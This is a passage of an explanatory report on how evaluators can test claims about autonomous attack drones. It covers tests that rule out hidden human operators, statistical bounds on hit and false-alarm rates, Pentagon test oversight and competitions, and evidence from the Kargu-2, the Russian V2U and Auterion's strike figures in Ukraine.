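A program that judges distance from a vehicle's apparent height has to assume its real height. If the program expects a vehicle three metres tall and the evaluator puts out a convincing replica 2.4 metres tall, it should overestimate the distance by 25 percent, recording a replica 200 metres away as 250 metres away. A surveyed position loaded from a file would not contain that error. The company could add the error to the log afterwards, so the evaluator should copy the log as soon as the drone lands.

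### Reaction time

Scaleout reports that its software takes about 30 milliseconds to detect objects in a picture, whereas a person needs roughly 200 milliseconds or more to react to something on a screen. These figures are not directly comparable, because the drone still has to act on what it detects. At 30 frames a second, it may wait 33 milliseconds for the next picture, take 30 to detect objects in it, and wait another 33 for the next steering cycle, for a total of just under 100 milliseconds.

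If video takes 50 milliseconds to reach a remote pilot and the command takes 20 to return, the total delay, including the pilot's reaction time, is at least 270 milliseconds. At 20 metres a second, the drone travels about two metres before the software responds and more than five before the pilot does, so a good tracking system can measure the difference.

A fast response to an unpredictable event is strong evidence that nobody was steering remotely at that moment. The event must be unpredictable because a pilot who knows when a vehicle will move can start the turn early. A slow response does not prove that a human was piloting, since an autonomous system can also be slow. Scaleout's program, for example, averages its position estimates over successive detections, and if it waited for five of them before turning, the delay would grow to about 230 milliseconds.

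Fast steering also does not show who chose the target. Even if Auterion's drones in Maryland had reacted in a few milliseconds, a person would still have picked the tank. To test target selection, the evaluator can uncover a more valuable vehicle at a random moment and measure how long the drone takes to turn towards it. People take longer to compare several objects than to react to one, so the difference in response time between person and machine should be larger in this test.

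Reaction time can rule out a human operator but can't confirm one. No company can train an operator to respond in 100 milliseconds, but a company that wants regulators to believe an operator approves every strike can program a two-second delay.

### More drones than pilots, and borrowed hardware

An evaluator can also ask the company to fly more drones at once than it has people to steer. Auterion flew at least twenty drones in one swarm during an exercise in Hawaii in November 2025. Meier told Janes, a defence publisher, that the architecture could support hundreds, but the exercise does not show that it can.

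Using many drones does much less to rule out a person who only picks targets than a person who flies them. If each choice takes five seconds, one person could pick targets for forty drones during a 200-second search. The evaluator has to make the drones need decisions at the same time, for example by revealing a new target to each of twenty drones at once and allowing five seconds to respond. The company would then need about twenty people to pick the targets. They could work from far away through satellite links, so the evaluator has to record radio emissions as well as count the people at the range.

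Companies do not always publish the ratio of people to drones. InfoCom reports that two American firms, AeroVironment and Applied Intuition, demonstrated a swarm in which a person only watched the mission, but did not say how many drones one operator could control. A buyer should ask for that number and then test the swarm with more drones than that.

Repeating the test with the evaluator's own hardware removes any receiver hidden in the company's drone. This should be feasible with Scaleout's software, because the computer in its article is an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, which hobbyists can buy, as Tom's Hardware points out. The company might object that the software works only with its own calibrated camera, which could be true because the distance formula depends on the camera. The evaluator could then inspect and keep that camera and replace everything else. A stored target would be copied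 over with the software, so this check has to be combined with the surprise scenario.

### A cut link and an open link

A link-cut test can rule out a human operator only after the cut. If a person gave the drone a coordinate, a photograph of one vehicle or a search area containing only one vehicle before take-off, that person had already chosen the target, and the drone needs no link to reach it. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* similarly notes that drones that cannot communicate with one another can still be deadly if they have GPS, some autonomy and a preprogrammed target. It gives Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian air bases as an example, though other accounts say pilots steered the drones over mobile phone networks.

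An open link is also weak evidence that someone is steering the drone, because it has many legitimate uses besides calling the drone back. Scaleout's drones send their detections to the ground whenever a link is available. GA-ASI (2026), the aircraft company of General Atomics, describes a flight in which an uncrewed jet used a satellite link to coordinate with others while flying autonomously. Suppose that 95 percent of genuine live-fire demonstrations and all staged ones keep a link open. An evaluator who initially puts the probability that a demonstration is genuine at 30 percent should lower it to about 29 percent after learning that the link was open.

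The standby pilot in Sweden is therefore no sign of fraud. But the pilot and the link gave the organisers the means to help the drone, and only a different test could show that they did not help it.

### The Swedish test as proof

The claim needs rewriting before anyone can prove it. A testable version would be that people give the drone a search area and an order of priority before launch, and that in snow and daylight it then finds vehicles in that area, ranks them by that order, and reaches the top-ranked one with no human input after launch.

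The test could run as follows.

1. Scaleout hands over everything the drone will run, and both sides record the hash.
2. The evaluator installs the software on hardware it has bought and keeps the drones under guard.
3. Out of the company's sight, the evaluator draws lots for the search area, the vehicles' positions and the order of priority, and enters the area and the order itself. The area contains two vehicles of the top-ranked type, several others and an undersized replica.
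4. Another draw decides whether the drone flies with its data link or with the receivers removed.
5. After launch, but before the drone can see the vehicles, one top-ranked vehicle drives away and a less valuable one takes its place.
6. Recorders log all radio traffic, trackers log the vehicles' positions, and the evaluator copies the drone's log before the company can touch it.

Step 5 has to come before the drone sees the vehicles because Scaleout's software is designed to return to a target's last known position. If the vehicle left after the drone saw it, an autonomous drone could fly to the empty spot and appear to be following a stored route.

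Removing the receivers also prevents the standby pilot from taking control, so the drone should carry chalk instead of explosive, and a timer should stop its motors if it flies too long. The test range may also require an emergency switch with its own receiver, wired only to the motors. Someone could use that switch to hide failures by stopping every flight that is going badly, so the evaluator should hold it and count each stop as a failure.

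| Result over repeated flights | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| The drone succeeds with the link and fails without it | A person or a computer on the ground did part of the work |
| It flies to where the departed vehicle stood | The drone had a stored position |
| It attacks the same type whatever order the evaluator draws | The company fixed the priority in advance |
| It fails equally often with and without the link | The recogniser is weak in these conditions; a hidden operator remains possible in other demonstrations |
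| It follows the drawn order equally well with and without the link | Software on the drone chose the vehicle |

The rewritten claim includes no success rate. The last result would prove it for that range and weather, provided the evaluator had kept the drawn scenario secret.

The equipment is cheap by military standards. Auterion's chief executive bought the Maryland tank online for a little over $100,000, and inflatable targets cost far less. Scaleout's consent would probably be harder to get, because the evaluator would also learn which vehicles and positions the software misses.

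## Independent tests of how well a system performs

Even after rewriting, the Swedish claim contained no success rate, the figure a buyer needs most. After ruling out a hidden operator, an evaluator still has to find out how often the software is right and how much worse it gets when conditions change.

### Developer trials and operational tests

In a developer's trial, engineers look for faults. They choose the conditions, run the system themselves and change the software between runs, which helps them improve the system but makes the trial a poor measure of its performance. An operational test puts a finished version in the hands of typical users, but it isn't necessarily independent. An army that badly wants a weapon may run the test itself and choose easy conditions. In an independent evaluation, somebody with no stake in the result approves the test plan and reports the outcome.

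The National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023) summarises a 2022 workshop at which Jane Pinelis, who then worked on AI assurance at the Pentagon, described four stages of AI testing. Testers first run the model in a laboratory on data they have held back from its developer. They then connect it to the older equipment it has to work with, and then add the human operator. The operational test comes last.

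For the hypothetical tank-hunting drone, the first stage would test the recognition software on photographs it hasn't seen before. The second would check that the software keeps up with the drone's camera, and the third whether an operator notices when it marks a tractor as a tank. In the fourth, soldiers would fly the drone against tank crews trying to hide. A company that quotes its laboratory score as the drone's hit rate is leaving out the last three stages, where the drone could still fail.

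### How many successes a claim needs

If a system's true success rate is p, it will succeed n times in a row with probability pⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would produce such a run less than 5 percent of the time. The lowest rate they cannot reject is the 95 percent lower bound:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/n).

| Successes, with no failures | Success rate the run supports |
| --- | --- |
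| 1 | At least 5% |
| 3 | At least 37% |
| 29 | At least 90% |
| 59 | At least 95% |
| 299 | At least 99% |

Most public demonstrations show only one successful strike, which is enough to support a claim that the success rate is at least 5 percent, but no higher bound. The probability that a claim is true differs from this bound because it also depends on what the evaluator believed beforehand.

The invented company claims that its drone hits nine times in ten. Twenty-nine hits without a miss would support this, but a drone with exactly that hit rate will do this less than 5 percent of the time. With one miss, the ministry needs 46 flights to support the same rate. If 36 of 40 flights hit, which matches the advertised rate, the lower bound on the drone's true hit rate is only about 79 percent. A ministry that must be sure of 90 percent therefore needs either a drone that hits more often than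 that or a great many flights.

The formula assumes that the evaluator counts every attempt, that the chance of success is the same each time, and that the results are independent. Twenty flights on one afternoon may not be independent, because the same low sun helps or hurts all of them. The software also has to stay the same throughout.

Varied conditions make testing expensive. Suppose the ministry cares about snow or bare ground, daylight or dusk, netting or none, and jamming or none, which makes sixteen combinations. Supporting a 90 percent hit rate in each one takes 16 × 29 = 464 flights without a miss. If every flight destroys a $30,000 drone, the flights cost about $14 million. Supporting 95 percent takes 944 flights.

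The ministry could instead spread 59 flights over all sixteen combinations. If every flight succeeded, the results would support an average success rate of 95 percent over that mix, but each combination would have been tested only three or four times. The average could also hide a weakness, since a drone that always fails in one combination could still succeed 94 percent of the time overall. An enemy who discovered the weakness would try to create those conditions as often as possible.

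Testing for rare but serious failures takes far more trials. Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce a scale from safety engineering that limits how often a protective function may fail when it is needed. The lowest level allows failure up to 10 percent of the time, and the highest up to 0.01 percent. By the formula, it would take 29 trials without a failure to support a claim of meeting the lowest level and almost 30,000 to support a claim of meeting the highest. Flying that many missions to check a function that stops a drone from attacking without approval would be impractical.

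Former White House officials Anjana Rajan and Jonathan Ring argue in Defense One's *The AI arms race will be won on mathematical proof* (2025) that AI weapons need mathematical proof because tests cover only the conditions that testers create. They cite a DARPA project that used proofs to secure a quadcopter's flight software, which expert teams then failed to hack. Formal methods cannot verify a tank recogniser, however, so their broader claim that a proven system will behave as intended in conditions nobody has imagined is too strong for that kind of system.

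### False alarms and missed targets

Target-recognition software can miss a real target or raise a false alarm, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. Suppose a drone's software flags 90 percent of tanks and wrongly flags 10 percent of other vehicles. If the company tests it on a range with equal numbers of each, about 90 percent of the vehicles it flags will be tanks. If the army then uses it over countryside where one vehicle in a hundred is a tank, and the error rates stay the same, only about 8 percent of the vehicles it flags will be tanks.

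| | Test range: 50 tanks, 50 other vehicles | Countryside: 10 tanks, 990 other vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tanks flagged | 45 | 9 |
| Tanks missed | 5 | 1 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 5 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are really tanks | 90% | 8% |

The software is 90% accurate in both places, with the same error rates. But in the countryside, eleven of every twelve alarms are false because there are so many more tractors and lorries to misidentify. A program that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate there, even though it would find no tanks.

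The company would have to cut the false alarm rate from 10 percent to 1 percent for about half of the alarms in the countryside to be real. An evaluator could test for that fairly cheaply by filming ordinary traffic. If 299 unrelated civilian vehicles pass without an alarm, the result supports a false alarm rate of 1 percent or less in similar traffic.

Developers can always reduce false alarms by raising the level of confidence the software must reach before it flags anything, but it will then miss more tanks. Testers therefore have to measure the false alarm rate and the miss rate at the same setting. This matters for American drone swarms because the Pentagon has asked for software whose confidence thresholds can change during a mission, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm 'crucible'* (2026). A false alarm rate measured at one threshold no longer holds once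 an operator changes the threshold.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that a Royal Air Force inquiry blamed a combination of factors, including how the Patriot classified targets, the firing rules and the battery's autonomous operation. Friendly aircraft greatly outnumbered enemy missiles in that war, so even a low false alarm rate was dangerous.

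### Two cases of distribution shift

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental program for recognising missiles. The testers first gave it data from a sensor looking at a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle, then data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the second sensor's data.

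The 90 percent figure was the program's own confidence in its answers, although people often retell this as a fall in accuracy from 90 percent to 25. Simpson said the program performed well with the first sensor but gave no measured accuracy for it. An account in Air Force Times places the 25 percent "in real conditions", although Defense One describes only a test with a second sensor. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it is impossible to tell from this case which change caused the poor result. Simpson blamed the training data.

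The program's false confidence may be the more useful part of this example. A program should be right in about nine out of ten cases where it reports 90 percent confidence, and an evaluator can check this by comparing its reported confidence with its results. If a program's confidence drops on unfamiliar pictures, it can be set up to refer them to a person. This program would have continued without referring them. Missy Cummings told Defense One that such failures come from training on too much data from one vantage point and too little from others. An air force can't easily fix that for Russian or Chinese missiles because it can seldom photograph them from every side.

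Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, describes a DARPA test in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers spent six days training a detector to recognise people by having Marines walk around in front of it. They then challenged eight Marines to reach the device undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for about 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree.

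This is a second-hand anecdote with no published data. Eight evasions in a row would support an evasion rate of at least 69 percent if they were independent, but the Marines presumably planned together. Still, the engineers had data on how Marines walk and had not thought to collect any on how they somersault, so the Marines' success shows why a test needs people who are trying to beat the system.

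Recognition software has improved a great deal since these tests, so neither shows how accurate current models are. More recent Air Force results cover planning as well as recognition. Breaking Defense (2025) reported in September that AI wrote battle plans faster than people did, but that some of the plans were wrong. The title of TWZ's article, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, is similarly mixed; a hallucination is a plausible output that the software has made up. Speed is easy to measure in such a test, but finding the wrong plans requires an expert to read them all, which may take longer than the staff would have needed to write their own.

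### What testers ask for

Testers can't try every combination of conditions, so they have to predict performance in the ones they skip. Porter, Bieber and colleagues (2020), researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that works for the Pentagon, argue in *Trustworthy Autonomy* that this requires knowing how the system reaches its decisions. If testers learn that a tank recogniser relies on the shape of the gun barrel, they can expect trouble with any tank whose barrel is hidden behind a wall, even if no test included a wall. Without that knowledge, they would have only a record of where it had worked.

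Porter and colleagues therefore want the government to obtain rights to the decision software and the data it produces. They report that companies' proprietary claims had already prevented testers from seeing how several otherwise transparent systems worked. They also want each system to record its own inputs and decisions, so that exercises and real missions provide test data too.

Engineers need to build recording into a system from the start, so buyers should demand logs before signing the contract. At the National Academies workshop, Dave Coppler, an Air Force tester, said that without hooks in the algorithms his community had no idea how to look inside them. Chad Bieber, by then at the Pentagon's AI office, added that testers cannot count on seeing even the inputs and outputs of an AI component inside a larger product, and that adding instruments later might change how the software runs.

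Some offices did not identify which of their systems needed such testing. Porter and colleagues recount that the Pentagon's Joint AI Center asked acquisition programmes to report whether they involved AI. None said they did, but the centre's own count was several hundred. Disagreement over definitions and worries about budgets may each explain part of the discrepancy.

The Pentagon's rules for buying AI now cover testing better than what happens afterwards. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) applied the Pentagon's planning rules for software to two imaginary programmes, one that recommends targets from images, radar and intercepted signals and one that is an ordinary flight planner. They rated the rules for the targeting programme on five subjects. Only testing received the top rating, and that was because of supplementary guidance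 that a programme office could overlook. The rules on data, traceability, later updates and human oversight were only partly specific enough to act on.

Two of those gaps matter for test results. The rules do not clearly require a record linking each release to its training data, model weights and settings, so investigators might be unable to tell whether a bad target recommendation came from poisoned data or a hacked program. The rules also do not fully specify how much performance has to fall before the office retrains and retests the model, so a success rate measured in March could stay in the file long after it stopped being accurate. Only the author with acquisition experience did the coding, so the ratings are one person's judgment, and the study covers written policy, not what offices do in practice.

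### The Pentagon's test office

The United States has an unusually strong institution for independent testing, though it is much smaller than it was two years ago. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 because lawmakers felt they lacked a clear view of how weapons performed. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* reports that, by law, no weapon system can enter full production without the office's approval.

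The office must approve test plans and report results for programmes above certain costs. Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025) gives the thresholds as $525 million for research and development, in 2020 dollars, or $3 billion for procurement. Many AI weapons cost too little to reach either. An order for 2,000 of the invented drones at $30,000 each would cost $60 million, a fiftieth of the procurement threshold.

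In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. Accounts of the previous size differ because some count authorised posts and others count people. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reviewed the effects, and Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports its main figures:

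| | Before the order | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civilian posts | 126 authorised | 45 by September 2025 |
| Programmes under oversight | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |
| Programmes per post | About 2 | Almost 4 |

Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or completed testing. But the remaining staff told GAO that they were covering more weapons, often outside their fields, and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. This gap matters because many claims about autonomous drones depend on how they behave under jamming. The office also covered only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast track for fielding weapons. GAO concluded that the changes made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a case where this had happened.

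Hegseth called much of DOT&E's work redundant and expected to save $300 million a year. Anonymous sources told Defense News that senior leaders were also annoyed by the office's decision to oversee Golden Dome, President Trump's missile-defence project. Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* thought the cuts could speed up fielding but weaken independent oversight. The order also ended all work for DOT&E by the Institute for Defense Analyses, which had written the roadmap for testing autonomous systems.

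By August 2026, DOT&E had removed its public reports, including old ones, from its website. Reading them now requires a Defense Department access card, so an ally without one has less evidence than it had in 2024. An official said that adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into profiles of American weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is reasonable, and inspectors face the same conflict between proof and secrecy. But the law requires the office to publish its annual reports, and critics see the removal as another way to avoid scrutiny.

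### Swarm Forge and Drone Dominance

While the test office was shrinking, the Pentagon started large competitive trials. Through Swarm Forge, its AI office (CDAO) looks for groups of drones that can work together with little human help. In its call for proposals, *Swarm Forge Prototype Project* (2026), CDAO asked companies to fly at least four drones at once and to complete whole missions, such as finding and striking a target, autonomously and with poor or no communications. Drones from different makers had to cooperate. The trials, called Crucibles, take place every quarter, and successful systems are supposed to reach military units within 90 days.

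ExecutiveGov reports that the office chose 25 companies for the second Crucible, scheduled for June. RTVI puts the number of companies in the programme at 27 and says that Auterion would face another round in September, against competitors including Anduril, Lockheed Martin and Palantir. No scores from the June event appear to be public.

The requirements suit a test of autonomy because they combine target recognition with disrupted links. But four drones in one swarm are not four independent trials, because they share software, weather and information. If a company completed three missions without a failure, the results would support, with 95 percent confidence, a success rate of only 37 percent or higher. The Pentagon has also asked for drones that learn in the field, and test results would describe these drones less accurately as learning changed their behavior.

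Drone Dominance, a larger programme for buying cheap attack drones, does publish scores. In its first round, military operators with two hours' training on each system flew the drones through combat scenarios. The Shrike 10 Fiber, from the London company Skycutter, won with 99.3 points out of 100, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026). The American company Neros came second with 87.5. A person steers the Shrike through a fibre-optic cable up to 20 kilometres long, so jamming has no effect. Its score is therefore evidence of how well a remotely controlled drone performs, not of AI capability.

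Neros came first in the confined-space part of the second round of the Pentagon's drone competition and received an order for 14,000 drones, according to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (2026). Its drone flies itself to a target an operator has selected. The Pentagon bases the size of each order on rank, which gives companies a strong reason to bring drones that work.

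Luck can also affect who wins a competition. Forty-nine companies each brought 20 drones to the second round's qualifier, according to Alaska Native News' *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*. If every drone had a true hit rate of 80 percent, the chance that at least one company hit with all 20 would be 1 − (1 − 0.8²⁰)⁴⁹, or about 43 percent. Twenty hits in a row normally support a rate of at least 86 percent, so a buyer looking only at the winner would overrate it. Testing the winner again and counting only the new flights would correct for this. Neros placed second in the first round, then first in confined spaces and third in long-range strikes in the second round. Those repeated results are better evidence than any single win.

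Travis Metz, who manages the programme, told the Senate that the first leaderboard was "a snapshot" of how the invited companies performed in particular scenarios, not a list of the best drones in America. A competition ranks only its entrants under the conditions of the test, so an army facing different weather or a different enemy has to judge for itself how far the results apply.

Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, has also compared rival swarms from two industry teams in field tests. The British Army then experimented with a swarm of eight aircraft for eight weeks. Dstl called the work a success in its announcement, which includes no success or failure rates.

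### General benchmarks and fast field trials

Khlaaf and Myers West object to using general benchmarks, which score a model on a broad set of tasks, as evidence that it is fit for war. They point out that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no test for vehicles in general. Seeing a model solve puzzles likewise gives a commander little idea of how well it selects targets. They add that errors accumulate when several AI steps follow one another. If a system transcribes an intercepted call, translates it, identifies the speaker and locates the phone, and each step is right 90 percent of the time independently of the others, all four are right only 66 percent of the time.

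Their argument is strongest against using a high general score as proof. A low score is more informative, and they rely on one when they cite poor results in Arabic as a reason to distrust models that process intercepts in Gaza. They also write that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data. That claim seems too strong now that general models handle many problems they have not seen before. But the main objection does not depend on it, because a model that can do nearly everything may still confuse snow-covered tractors and tanks.

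Supporters of fast field trials are also dissatisfied with paper scores. In these trials, soldiers use the actual drone for the actual task before the design is obsolete. A tester at the National Academies workshop said the Pentagon usually takes two or three years to accept, fund and explore a new concept, and a drone maker may replace its software many times in that period. Pinelis also favoured small, frequent tests in several settings over one big test at the end. Hegseth has said that the Pentagon means to accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce risk in operations.

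Khlaaf and Myers West accept field testing, which they describe as a progression from war games and simulation to live operations, with further checks after deployment. But they are wary of speed without fixed standards. They criticise the Pentagon for following its task force on generative AI with a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" whose test methods were largely unspecified. A trial like Drone Dominance meets their demand for a realistic task but not their demand for a threshold set in advance, since one entrant will finish first even if all of them perform poorly.

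The two positions are compatible for a cheap drone that an operator aims. A miss costs the army a few thousand dollars, and quick trials with repeat orders will eliminate bad designs. For software that selects its own targets, a false alarm can kill civilians, and showing that this is rare takes far more trials than any week-long competition provides.

Porter and colleagues suggest a way to collect those trials without waiting years, and compare it to the training of hospital doctors. The army first fields only the least risky function, under supervision. On real missions, the software also records what it would have done with the riskier functions, and testers compare those decisions with what actually happened. A drone that a person aims could log its own choice of target on every flight, so a thousand flights would yield a thousand choices at little extra cost. These records would measure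 false alarms well but would be less useful for learning how an enemy reacts, because the drone never acts on the choices it logs.

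## Combat records and recovered weapons

An army at war flies far more missions than any test programme could afford. The Hornet, an American drone, has an optical system that uses AI to detect, follow and attack targets. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, cites a defence source who confirmed that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in three months. Even the earlier testing example had only 944 flights, less than a tenth as many.

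War also creates conditions that tests reproduce poorly. The enemy changes its jamming and camouflage in response to whatever worked last month. The crews are tired, the drones have spent weeks in the back of a lorry, and the company's engineers are not there to restart the software.

But the Hornet figure counts drones used, not targets hit. The army that uses a weapon decides what to record and which recordings to publish. A strike video also looks the same whether a person or a program steered the weapon. Some records are fake. Arab Reform Initiative's *AI and the US-Israel-Iran War* describes AI-generated satellite pictures, often built on real Google Earth images, that falsely showed American bases in the Gulf as destroyed.

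Even a complete and accurate record can mislead, because commanders do not assign drones at random. For example, an army with both piloted and self-steering drones might send most of the self-steering ones where jamming is heaviest.

| | Quiet sectors | Jammed sectors | All flights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Piloted drones | 63 hits in 90 flights (70%) | 1 hit in 10 (10%) | 64% |
| Self-steering drones | 8 hits in 10 flights (80%) | 36 hits in 90 (40%) | 44% |

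The self-steering drone hits more often in both kinds of sector, but its overall hit rate is 20 points lower, so an evaluator who has only the totals would recommend the wrong drone.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored an arms embargo for the Security Council, described how forces loyal to the government in Tripoli drove back Khalifa Haftar's forces in 2020. The Panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using machine vision.

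Many news reports went further than the Panel, presenting its account of the Kargu-2 in Libya as perhaps the first time an autonomous weapon had hunted people. The Panel places the Kargu-2 in Libya and says it has a mode that needs no data link, but does not identify any attack in which that mode was switched on. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the Panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed anyone.

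News coverage made the evidence look stronger than it was. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) said the UN experts implied that soldiers had probably died. An article in The Verge, reproduced as teaching material in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, was more careful, but it took the Panel's phrase "significant casualties" to mean Haftar's troops, when the Panel was referring to his forces' Pantsir air-defence systems.

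For this part of its report, the Panel drew on confidential military contacts, UN mission reporting, published analyses, its own analysis and social media. The report's annex on the Kargu-2 is a single infographic. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, a French analysis, notes that fighting and the pandemic forced the investigators to work mostly remotely. It expresses doubt that anyone could establish the drones' full autonomy without equipment to intercept their radio traffic.

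Experts who read the same paragraphs disagreed. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on unconventional weapons, told The Verge that the Panel "heavily implies" the use of machine learning. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but that nobody necessarily knew whether it had been. He added that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same battle, so it was hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

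The Turkish denials do not settle the matter either. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, as saying that Turkish procedures for the final order to strike ruled out such an attack, but that giving the drone this capability was technologically possible. STM's chief executive insisted that an operator has to press a button, according to The EurAsian Times, but STM had advertised onboard machine-learning algorithms that could respond to vehicles and people.

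Nobody could easily tell afterwards which mode the drone had used, because the two modes differ by a software setting and the drone destroys itself when it strikes. As Kallenborn put it, a Kargu-2 used autonomously looks exactly like one used manually. Radio recordings from the hours of the attack, the control station's logs or an unexploded drone with its memory intact could have helped. Under the September 2026 characterization, an inspector would not need to know which mode was used in the attack.

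### What a recovered drone shows

In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency published details of the parts in the V2U, an attack drone that Russian forces were using on the Sumy front. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes the agency's assessment that the V2U can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (Long War Journal, 2025) describes the drone's computer, camera, storage drive and downward-facing laser sensor. The table sets out what such parts imply.

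| Part | What it supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin computer | The drone can run recognition software in flight | Which program it runs, and how well |
| Camera and 128-gigabyte drive | It can navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures | Whether it also uses the camera to choose targets |
| Downward laser sensor | It can measure its height and perhaps match the terrain | Anything about targets |
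| Only one satellite navigation module | The designers expected jamming and relied on other methods | Whether those methods work |
| Mobile phone modem | A person could watch and steer where there is coverage | Whether anyone did so on a given flight |
| No receiver or cable of any kind | Nobody steered it after launch | Whether a person chose the target beforehand |

The drive is large enough to store imagery for navigation. At half a metre per pixel and three bytes per pixel, a square kilometre of imagery takes 12 megabytes, so the drive could hold more than 10,000 square kilometres without compression.

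The computer alone does not prove autonomous targeting, because an engineer could install one just to keep a drone pointed at a target that its operator has already marked. By 2023, examinations of the Lancet, Russia's best-known loitering munition, had found an older Jetson module, although its crews normally flew it over a video link.

Published accounts also disagree about whether a person can control the V2U. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, by the American think tank CSIS, reports that intercepted V2Us lacked the communication parts needed for operator control, and concludes that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous system in combat. But Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* describes a modem-router with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, and UNITED24 Media reports that operators can use that connection to fly the drone manually.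 The accounts may concern different batches, or CSIS may mean that the drones had no ordinary radio-control receiver. Either way, because some V2Us contain a modem, examining their parts cannot rule out a human operator.

The SIM card may help Ukraine check whether a person was steering the drone. Ten minutes of video at one megabit per second would appear in the mobile operator's records as about 75 megabytes of uploads. If the card sent far less than that, a person was probably not steering by the drone's camera, but could still have chosen the target, which would have taken only a few bytes.

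CSIS also bases its conclusion on behaviour that observers reported, including independent target selection and groups of V2Us that recognised one another by painted markings. Witnesses can see markings and formations but not who or what selected a target, so the report of independent target selection is an inference.

Tom's Hardware quotes the Ukrainian general Vladyslav Klochkov, who said that the MS001, a new version of Russia's long-range Shahed attack drone, "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands". Its thermal camera and Jetson Orin make that possible, but here too the parts do not prove his other claim, that the drone picks the most valuable target. Ukraine has good reason to stress the danger, because it wants more air defences and tighter controls on chip exports. Calibre Defence is more cautious about the V2U, which it thinks could find and attack Ukrainian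 forces on its own if its makers have trained the models effectively.

Software recovered from a drone could show whether the drone chose its own targets. Investigators who copy its memory may find the recognition model, the mission file and a flight log. A model with labels for howitzers and lorries is for finding targets, whereas one that only matches landscapes is a navigation aid. A mission file with a single coordinate would mean a person had chosen the target before launch. If the model runs, investigators can test it on new footage and measure its misses and false alarms. They can also check whether the program waits for an approval message before it attacks.

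Investigators often get incomplete evidence from a recovered drone. Encryption or crash damage may make its memory unreadable, and the enemy may have replaced the program since the drone was lost. Recovered drones are also an unrepresentative sample. A drone that works properly usually blows up, so most of those recovered were jammed, shot down or faulty. Investigators can learn what the weapon contains from these drones, but they can't estimate its success rate.

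### Auterion's 6,000 strikes

Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says that drones with its technology have carried out about 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, according to RTVI. He also says that drones have used automatic target recognition in hundreds of strikes. If "hundreds" means between 200 and 900, these make up 3 to 15 percent of the total. In the rest, the software presumably steered towards a target that a person had picked, as it did in Maryland. Army Recognition describes Auterion's Skynode module as providing automatic guidance to a target the operator has selected. The Institute for the Study of War found in 2025 that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

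Auterion has also announced that it shipped more than 30,000 Skynode Strike kits to Ukraine. The number of strikes divided by the number of kits, about 20 percent, is a very poor measure of how often the kits succeed. Some kits may still be in storage, some drones may have crashed on the way, and the two figures come from different dates. It is also unclear whether a "strike" means an attack or a hit.

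If Meier's total is roughly right, it is good evidence that Ukrainian crews use guidance software on a large scale. However, the total comes from the seller and does not include misses.

### Helsing's HX-2

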